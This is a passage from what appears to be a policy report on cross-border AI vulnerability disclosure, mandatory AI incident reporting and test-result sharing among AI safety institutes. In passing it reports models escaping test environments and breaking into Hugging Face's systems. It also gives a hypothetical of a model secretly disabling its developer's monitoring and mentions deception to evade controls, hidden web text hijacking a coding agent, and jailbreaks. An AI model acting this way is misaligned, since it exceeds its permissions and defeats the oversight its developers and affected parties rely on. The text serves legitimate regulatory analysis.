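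Experts quoted by Cybersecurity Dive in August disagreed about its value. Alex Stamos of the AI security firm Corridor saw no need for the government to step in, since the private sector was doing well and Congress had already given the awareness role to CISA. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Fable 5 bypass, thought a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected could be valuable. But Moussouris warned that CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a programme of this size, and that the Treasury had no history of working with researchers. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months.

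Companies also want to know whether they can be sued for taking part. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share qualifying threat information. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a senior official told reporters in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Companies should check whether the Act is still in force before relying on it.

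The launch announcement does not give foreign governments a role in Gold Eagle. Foreign researchers can still send reports through VINCE, and CERT/CC can contact makers anywhere in the world, but foreign CSIRTs have no published right to warnings from the clearinghouse.

| | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Cyber Resilience Act | 2021 vulnerability rules | Gold Eagle |
| Who reports | Manufacturers | Providers of network products | Anyone who chooses to |
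| Trigger | Active exploitation or a severe incident | Discovery of a vulnerability | Discovery of a software vulnerability, mainly with AI |
| First deadline | 24 hours | Two days | None |
| First official recipient | National CSIRT, and normally ENISA | Industry ministry | CERT/CC, through VINCE |
| Recipients abroad | Other EU countries | Only the product's provider, until the flaw is public | No published terms |

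### When the finder and the product are in different countries

If a researcher in Shanghai discovers that hidden text in a web page makes an American coding agent run an attacker's commands, the Chinese rules allow the researcher to tell the American developer. Sending the same report to CERT/CC would break those rules unless the flaw was already public, and selecting several foreign recipients in FLARE-AI could also break them. It is unclear whether the researcher could use a bounty platform such as HackerOne, which is a foreign company and not the product's provider. The safest route is to send the report to the developer's own security address.

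If the developer sells its agent in China, it probably counts as a provider there too, and has two days to tell the Chinese ministry. Its American customers may not have a fix by then. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so they have a good argument that this duty doesn't apply to them. A company with a large Chinese business, such as Microsoft, has a weaker argument.

Log4Shell is the best-known case. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed normal coordinated disclosure and privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The Chinese ministry learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later, and then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because it had not reported promptly. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so officials seem to expect more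 from a large company than the two-day rule strictly requires, and Chinese AI companies will have noticed this.

Now suppose an American tester finds a similar flaw in a Chinese developer's agent. Chinese law doesn't normally bind the tester, who can inform CERT/CC and the developer together. If the developer is on the Entity List, the disclosure is subject to the US export rules. The developer has two days after receiving the report to pass it to the ministry. If Western cloud companies also host the model, the tester should consider warning them at the same time, since they may be able to add a filter while the developer works on a permanent fix.

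European and Chinese law can also conflict directly. If criminals exploit a flaw in a Chinese agent sold in Europe, its developer has 24 hours to warn a European CSIRT. The CSIRT is a foreign organisation other than the provider, so the Chinese ban appears to forbid the warning. The developer could reasonably argue that the ban is aimed at people who hunt for vulnerabilities and doesn't stop a company from reporting a flaw in its own product. But 24 hours is too short to find out whether the ministry agrees, so the developer should ask in advance.

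### Whether official collections feed state hacking

A list of unfixed flaws is useful to anyone who wants to break into computers, including the government that holds it. In 2023 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that China's rules help its government in this way. According to B2B Cyber Security's *China Unternehmen muessen Schwachstellen melden Hacker warten bereits*, its experts think the steady supply of zero-days (flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists) comes from the ministry's database. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the new rules probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days.

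The argument is plausible, because the rules require the ministry to pass reports to other state bodies, and the Atlantic Council's researchers found links between one of those bodies and the Ministry of State Security. But the evidence is circumstantial. Hackers could be finding more flaws themselves, or defenders could be noticing more attacks, and no one has publicly traced a particular report from the database to a break-in.

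Governments reply that they can't protect a power grid from a flaw they have never heard of. Intelligence agencies outside China also want vulnerabilities. The United States has a formal process for deciding which ones to keep for its own use, and the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, relied on a tool stolen from the National Security Agency. The published US policy exempts flaws that researchers report for prompt disclosure. Even so, the executive order had the Treasury consult the NSA's director when setting up Gold Eagle, so a Chinese or European developer might reasonably hesitate to use it.

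This worry applies least to the European system, because it mainly collects vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. A leak from a CSIRT would still help new attackers, but some attackers would already know about the vulnerability. China's two-day rule is not limited to vulnerabilities already in use.

Outside thieves are also a danger. Moussouris warns that criminals have no reason to hack a thousand organisations if they can "hit one bug jackpot". Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a cyber incident affected systems at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights financial crime. No public evidence connects the incident to Gold Eagle, but it shows that the department that houses the clearinghouse is a target.

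The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) proposes decentralised, industry-led disclosure instead of state-run clearinghouses, modelled on Anthropic's Glasswing programme. Decentralisation reduces what one break-in can reveal, but it works less well for a flaw that several developers share, unless they tell each other about it. A small coordinator that forwards reports and deletes them once the flaw is fixed might be better than either a permanent national store or no coordinator.

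How much detail officials need also depends on the model. A jailbreak prompt for a model on the developer's servers loses most of its value to attackers once the developer blocks it, but one for an open-weight model may keep working for years on copies that nobody updates. A reporter therefore has more reason to send officials only a description at first if the jailbreak affects an open-weight model.

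## Filing mandatory incident reports in several jurisdictions

Reporting a flaw to the developer is mostly voluntary, but the developer must report some incidents to a regulator. A company that sells one model worldwide may have to file several reports, each with its own trigger, deadline and form. The table gives the main AI rules and the Chinese cybersecurity rule most likely to apply to an AI company. Other laws, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires a warning within 24 hours, can require separate reports about the same event.

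| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy | Passing it abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death, serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Officials must protect confidential information | Only to regulators with a confidentiality arrangement |
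| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, in practice from December 2027 | Authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | Officials must protect confidential information | Only to regulators with a confidentiality arrangement |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | Exempt from the public-records law | The law lists no foreign recipient |
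| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | The state's new AI office, DIGIT | Exempt from the public-records law | The state has announced no arrangement |
| South Korea, financial guidelines (voluntary) | An AI incident that may grow into a systemic risk | Immediately | Financial supervisor | Officials' general duty of secrecy | No route specific to AI |
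| China, cybersecurity incident rules | A cyber incident above set levels of damage | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other operators | Infrastructure regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data | The rules provide no route |

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, but sets no number of days. The numbers come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for the first report:

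- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved or, for a death or a disruption of infrastructure, when it reasonably suspects that the model was the cause. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can group similar incidents if it meets the deadline for the earliest, and it must keep the records for at least five years.

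The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, and what the developer has done and recommends. The root-cause analysis, including the inputs that produced the harmful output, can wait for a later report. An engineer in another country would want that analysis more than anything in the first report, but the developer may not write it until months after the event.

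Developers who have not signed the Code, such as Meta, are still legally required to report incidents, but they have no fixed number of days in which to do so. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

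### High-risk systems and the postponed dates

Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants and AI that acts as a safety component in a lift. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The report is due once the provider has established that the system probably contributed to the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider learns of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

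The provider must investigate, but must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the incident's causes. An engineer who wants to patch a dangerous system immediately should therefore notify the regulator first and keep a copy of the old version.

Regulation 2026/1744 amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems. According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems tied to product-safety law. Article 73 is not among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers almost nothing while the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed. Systems already on the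 market when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The European Commission's consultation notice *AI Act* (September 2025) came with draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template. Both are based on an August 2026 start date for the reporting duty, so a company using them should take the dates from the amended Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

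California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
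- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

A bill analysis by the California State Assembly describes the threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The text of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, doesn't require this authority to be in California. If the danger is in Osaka, a developer could therefore argue that warning the police there meets the 24-hour duty, though it would be wise to tell California as well.

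Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's confidential portal (see Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The law doesn't limit this to Californians, so a researcher in Nairobi could use it, but officials only have to review the reports that developers send.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). DIGIT, an office in the state's financial regulator, opened the registration portal in November. A week later, the Attorney General announced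 a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting. The law takes effect in 2027, so a developer could soon have to report the same event to three American states.

### What the thresholds leave out

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the gap a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

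It isn't clear that European law would have required a report either. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and applies throughout a model's life. But the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test is run in real-world conditions. An accidental escape from a laboratory test onto someone else's servers doesn't fit well under either the exclusion or its exception.

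An incident can also meet the reporting threshold in the EU but not in California, or the reverse. Suppose criminals use a frontier model to shut down a Polish power grid for a day, costing €200 million but injuring no one. The developer probably has to report this to the AI Office within two days if the disruption counts as irreversible, but does not have to report it to California. Now suppose the model secretly disables its developer's monitoring during ordinary use, and the developer notices before any harm results. The developer may have to report this to California within 15 days, but under EU law it is probably only a near miss.

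On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations, which are not yet law, to expand incident reporting and let officials order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

### South Korea and China

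South Korea's AI Framework Act has been in force since January 2026 and puts safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which describes the law as of 30 July, neither the Act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision the study found is in voluntary guidelines for banks and other financial firms, under which a firm should tell its supervisor immediately if an AI incident might become a systemic risk. These guidelines don't apply to the company that built the model. A draft notice for developers of high-performance AI was out for consultation in July and may fill part of the gap. A developer whose servers in Korea are hacked must already report the intrusion within 24 hours under the country's older network law.

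China has no general duty to report AI safety incidents either, but two other sets of rules cover many of them. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that finds its public chatbot producing illegal content in China must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. Illegal content includes political content, so these reports cover much that a foreign safety institute would not consider a safety failure. They may also omit many incidents that the institute would count as safety failures.

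The other rules took effect in November 2025 and cover cybersecurity incidents in general. A company must report an incident once the damage passes a set threshold, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data or direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Most companies have four hours to report, far less than any of the European or American AI laws allow. An AI agent that wipes a client's database could easily cross the threshold, but a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon would not, because it doesn't damage a network or data.

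### Why the deadlines in twenty other jurisdictions can't be compared

The middle-power study is the broadest survey of incident-reporting duties so far. It covers places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, India, Brazil, Japan and the UK, and leaves out the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites using the same search terms. They accepted only original texts, not summaries or news, and asked an outside expert on each jurisdiction to check for omissions. When a completed search found no rule, they recorded the absence as a result, though a better search could still find one.

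The study's final set has 105 records on serious-incident reporting. Of these, 27 are provisions that require or recommend some kind of report, and 78 record the absence of such a provision. The study divides a workable duty into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, how long the reporter has, and what happens if nobody reports. Few of the 27 provisions have all four. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only three combine a fixed period with a penalty or other consequence. Two of those three are European, and the third applies to Brazilian courts. Outside the EU, the study found no binding duty in force that requires a model's provider to report a serious AI incident.

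Only six of the 27 provisions set a deadline in hours or days. Most of the others use words such as "promptly" or leave the period to a later rule. India's deadline is the shortest, with its cyber agency expecting reports of certain attacks, including those that use AI, within six hours. Brazil's 72-hour deadline applies to courts that use generative AI, and the EU's deadlines depend on how severe the harm is. Ranking these three by speed would mean very little, because they apply to different people after different events.

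Many of these rules also use reporting channels built for other events, such as data breaches or financial crime, and require a report only when one of those events occurs. If a model gives a bank's customers dangerous advice but there is no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment, the bank may not have to report it to anyone.

The study records what the texts require, which can differ from what companies do. For example, it found no binding AI law in Japan, but a Japanese interviewee said companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

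### Different forms and the OECD framework

A developer that owes two reports usually has to write them separately. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The law does not require a separate field for the model's name or version. The European report has nine parts, including the evidence and the root cause. An official who received both might not realise that they described the same event. According to act legal, the EU's template also has no clear field for whether a report is the first, an update or the final one.

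Public incident databases use different sources from regulators. The AI Incident Database groups press articles and other public reports into events, and names the alleged developer, the organisation using the system and the people harmed. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds events automatically in the news. Neither normally includes confidential reports to regulators, so their totals may reflect press coverage as much as safety.

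The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is meant to give all these reporting systems the same fields. Its 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, cover details such as the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system involved. If regulators used it, software could match a report filed in Tokyo with one filed in Brussels, and a developer could fill in the shared fields once.

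No government appears to have made the framework its mandatory reporting form, and there doesn't seem to be a public list of adopters. The European Commission has come closest, saying its approach to Article 73 "seeks alignment" with the framework. California's four fields don't follow the framework.

Shared fields would save work, but they wouldn't settle which incidents have to be reported. Two countries' forms could both have a box for "serious harm" even if one country's law counts a single broken leg and the other's requires 50 deaths. The official receiving a report would need to know which law the reporter had applied.

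### What each authority may do with a report

None of these laws automatically sends a report to another country outside the EU. What the receiving authority may do with it varies:

- The EU's AI Office can share a confidential report with a foreign regulator only under the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78 requires.
- California's Office of Emergency Services or Attorney General may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.
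- New York keeps the reports out of its public-records system. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing them with other states over a platform that financial regulators already use. The proposal doesn't extend to foreign governments.
- Chinese officials may use information they obtain under the Cybersecurity Law only for protecting cybersecurity. Sending it abroad would also raise the secrecy problems that apply to any Chinese state body.

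An incident report filed in California could still reach Britain indirectly if the state sent it to the federal government and a federal agency passed it to the UK's AI Security Institute. Both steps are optional, and the institute would have no way of knowing there was a report to request.

Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, providers of some high-risk systems built on their own models will have to report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The Office must promptly pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the incident happened. If an American company with a representative in Dublin has an incident in Lisbon, the Office must inform Ireland, but Portugal has to rely on the Office to use its general power to share information.

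California will start publishing anonymised incident totals in 2027. These may show foreign governments how common serious incidents are, but by law they must omit anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. SB 53 also allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require California to be sent a copy of the report. If Congress or a federal agency creates such a rule, the state could stop receiving some reports directly.

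*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, expects many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Most of these governments currently depend on the developer for this information, and the developer is generally free to share the same facts with others. After filing with the AI Office, a developer can send a copy to an institute in Tokyo the same afternoon, once it has removed personal data and checked for export controls, though a Chinese developer has much less freedom to do this.

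It helps to keep one internal record of the incident, noting exactly when staff learned each fact, and to write every report from it. Regulators may later compare the reports, and several deadlines depend on when the company became aware of the incident.

### Whether mandatory reporting drives out voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum and others worry that broad reporting duties discourage companies from sharing voluntarily. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty, and a committee advising its central bank recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach" to financial firms that come forward. The European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but lawyers at act legal are not sure that this will hold in practice. The Commission's position also wouldn't prevent a victim's lawyer from asking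 a court for the report.

The argument for mandatory reporting is that companies have the most reason to hide their worst incidents. In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug-bounty programme and did not tell the public for a year. American law already required companies to disclose such breaches. This did not stop Uber from hiding the breach, but it meant that hiding it had consequences. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. If reporting had been voluntary, Uber could have stayed silent without breaking any rule.

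The Hugging Face break-in is evidence to the contrary, since OpenAI disclosed it although California's law did not require a report. But it doesn't show that voluntary reporting works in general, because the victim was another company that could have disclosed the break-in itself. Outsiders have no comparable way of learning about a failure that stays inside a developer's own systems.

Aviation has combined mandatory and voluntary reporting for decades. American airlines must report accidents to federal investigators. Pilots can also report their own mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported there. That system has received more than two million reports, so mandatory accident reporting has not stopped people from volunteering information. AI companies may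 need stronger promises of confidentiality, because they compete more fiercely than pilots do and a frontier developer is much easier to identify from an anonymised report.

The aviation example supports a narrow reporting duty with a clear trigger, backed by penalties, and a protected voluntary channel for events below that trigger. AI has the beginnings of such a duty, but the middle-power study found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in its sample. Under the EU's Code, a developer may have to review its safety framework after a near miss, but the developer decides whether the event was serious enough to require a review, and therefore whether anyone else hears about it.

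A reporting trigger can also be too narrow. California's trigger covers deaths, injuries and deception, but it did not cover a model breaking into another company's computers. Other developers and foreign institutes could learn from such an event before someone gets hurt. Extending the trigger to unauthorised access to outside systems would close that gap without making every odd test result reportable.

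## Exchanging test results between AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes test models to find failures themselves, while regulators mostly wait for companies to report them. Nine countries and the EU belong to an international network in which their institutes compare testing methods.

### How the Network began

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to build a network for AI safety science. According to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), possible steps included sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents.

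The Network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement, but CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that US officials named Kenya instead as the last founding member. The United States was the first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch* lists four priorities: safety research, best practice for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and "global inclusion and information sharing".

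None of this is legally binding. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) wrote that it "is intended to" start a new phase of cooperation, and governments generally choose "intend" over "shall" when they don't want a text to create obligations. A member can withhold a dangerous result without breaking any Network rule, but to share one it must still comply with every privacy, export, secrecy and confidentiality restriction that applies to it.

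The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name and focus in San Diego in December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes narrower work on how to measure what models can do. The American institute, CAISI, also has political aims in the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

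### Three joint testing exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Several open and closed models, names withheld |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks: school maths, reading comprehension and general knowledge | About 700 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | About 1,500 agent tasks on data leaks and fraud, and two public cybersecurity benchmarks |
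| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Who ran the tests | The US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore for leaks and fraud, with variations by France and South Korea; the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia for cybersecurity |

The first exercise showed that competent teams can easily get different scores for the same model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore first measured 89.9% on the maths problems, while the UK got 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The three institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and how much the model was allowed to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

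The reading test included questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would invent answers. The US scored the model at 82.7%, Singapore at 77.5% and the UK at 73.3%. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions. No software error explained the gap. An official who received only one of these scores could think the model noticeably better or worse than a colleague abroad did. On a test of help with cyberattacks, a nine-point gap could decide whether a government issued a warning.

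The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) is the full report. Institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran them, and each institute checked the answers in one to three languages. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

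A third model also graded every answer, because human graders are slow and expensive. Its grades differed from the human grades on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, usually because it had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. An institute that receives a foreign test result should therefore ask who or what graded the answers.

Local law also affected the results. Canada's institute, which checked the Cantonese answers, found that some prompts meant to test copyright violations made no sense under Canadian law. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A model that helped someone copy the poem would fail the test even though copying it is legal in Canada.

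The third exercise tested agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, agents working in English behaved safely in only about 40% of the tasks on data leaks and fraud. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The two models used as graders disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full paper on the exercise, explains that the organisers used two grading models this time, rather than one, to get more points of reference and a more reliable picture of how well models grade.

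In the cybersecurity tests, the institutes first ran the same baseline, and then each changed something, such as the number of attempts. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment occurred in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed. This is more worrying for anyone comparing scores, because some of those failures may reflect the environment more than the model.

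The United States, which has the most leading developers, took part in the Network's first joint testing exercise but not the second or third, according to the published lists of participants. However, it hosted the San Diego meeting and still tests models with the UK.

### What the institutes have exchanged

The institutes have exchanged code, logs, translations, test tasks and human gradings, and the first exercise would not have found Singapore's problem without them. But nearly all of this material came from public benchmarks, and anyone could download most of the models. The organisers of the first exercise wrote that they were exploring methods rather than trying to produce new safety results. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the third exercise in much the same way, with a main focus on "improving testing methods,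 not ranking models".

The published reports also leave out the models' names, without which the results are of little use as warnings. In the second exercise, one of the two models did up to 31 percentage points worse than the other in Kiswahili on some kinds of harm, but the report calls them only Model A and Model B. The participating institutes presumably know which model did worse, but a Kenyan official or a Kenyan hospital choosing between the two can't tell from the report.

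*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa, classifies the second exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. The label is a little harsh, since both models were open-weight and Kenya could have run them itself with enough computing power, though small institutes tend to lack it. Kenya had a larger part in the third exercise, contributing new tasks and tools and helping to analyse the cybersecurity transcripts.

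The Network doesn't appear to have published anything about monitoring incidents, the other promise made in Seoul. It has no public incident channel, and the joint exercises did not cover findings from real use.

The UK and the United States have had more sensitive exchanges. UK AISI lists two joint pre-release tests, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both in late 2024, and the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Staff who test an unreleased model together see weaknesses that the public can't yet check. The list includes no pre-release test with any other foreign institute, although governments may have exchanged results privately.

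There are good reasons to keep test results for unreleased models out of a ten-member forum. Under Thurnherr's three tiers, the Network would not receive them until the model's release. The EU's representative is the AI Office, which can fine developers, so a company may object to sharing its unreleased model's failures with all ten members. The disadvantage is that the eight members outside the British-American exchange learn about a model's weaknesses when everyone else does.

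### The points of consensus and the first guide

In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agreed, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report each evaluation separately. They should check transcripts for errors, give a margin of uncertainty and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best or typical performance, which is roughly what separated the American and British reading scores in 2024. Finally, evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

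The members left open what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an answer that Canada's institute offered in July. The institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods but practise "selective disclosure", withholding details that attackers could misuse, such as test questions about biological weapons and insights into jailbreaks. Keeping test questions private also stops developers from training models on them.

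That rule is sensible for publication but provides less guidance on private exchange, where an institute might give a partner abroad the details it withholds from the public. The Network doesn't appear to have published a rule for private exchange.

The first best-practice guide came out at a meeting in Seoul the same month. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks that software can grade. Some of its advice would have prevented the problems in the joint exercises:

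- Start with a few test questions to make sure the software works before running the full set.
- Adjust instructions and settings on one part of the questions, typically 70% to 80%, and keep the rest unseen for the final score.
- Compare the grading model's decisions with human ones on a representative sample.
- Keep full logs, along with the model version, the company serving the model, the version of the test code and every setting.

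The last item is a good checklist for anyone sending a result abroad. The company serving the model matters because two cloud services can offer versions of the same model that perform differently, for example if one has compressed it to save money. A recipient who tests the wrong version may conclude that the sender made a mistake.

The guide does not cover red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, or how to interpret results, so it covers almost none of the findings that another government would most urgently need. The members plan to work on agents next. Under the guide, evaluators should record any jailbreaks they used to get round a model's safeguards during a capability test, and how well these worked, but there is no guidance on who else may see this sensitive record.

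### Agreements between pairs of governments

The UK has also signed separate agreements with several governments. Besides the Canadian partnership, there are three whose terms are at least partly public:

| | UK and US | UK and Australia | UK and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2024 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| What they plan to share | Information "across the breadth of their activities" | Information on new capabilities and risks, testing methods and research findings | "Best practice on AI evaluation" |
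| Joint work | At least one test of a publicly accessible model, research and possible staff exchanges | Research and possible staff exchanges | Aligned research priorities and exchanges of expertise |
| Stated limits | National laws, regulations and contracts | None in the official overview | Consistent with the EU AI Office's powers |

The American agreement is the broadest. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) only summarises it, but lists contracts among its limits, so a developer's non-disclosure agreement still binds the British institute. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that the two institutes would share access to models, which goes further than sharing reports about them.

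The UK's arrangements with Australia and Germany are vaguer about exchanging test results. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* both mention sharing information about what models can do, which could include test results. The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, includes a promise to share knowledge of how to test models, but not the results. Germany's minister said the cooperation reflected the country's EU membership and the AI Office's powers under EU law.

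The public versions of these agreements do not mention jailbreaks, set a deadline for sharing urgent results, or specify how the recipient must protect them. An official in London who has an alarming result can cite the agreements as a reason to contact counterparts in Canberra or Berlin, but not as permission to send it.

### How the UK and the EU get access to models

An institute can't share results for a model it hasn't tested, so everything above depends on access. Developers give it voluntarily in the UK.

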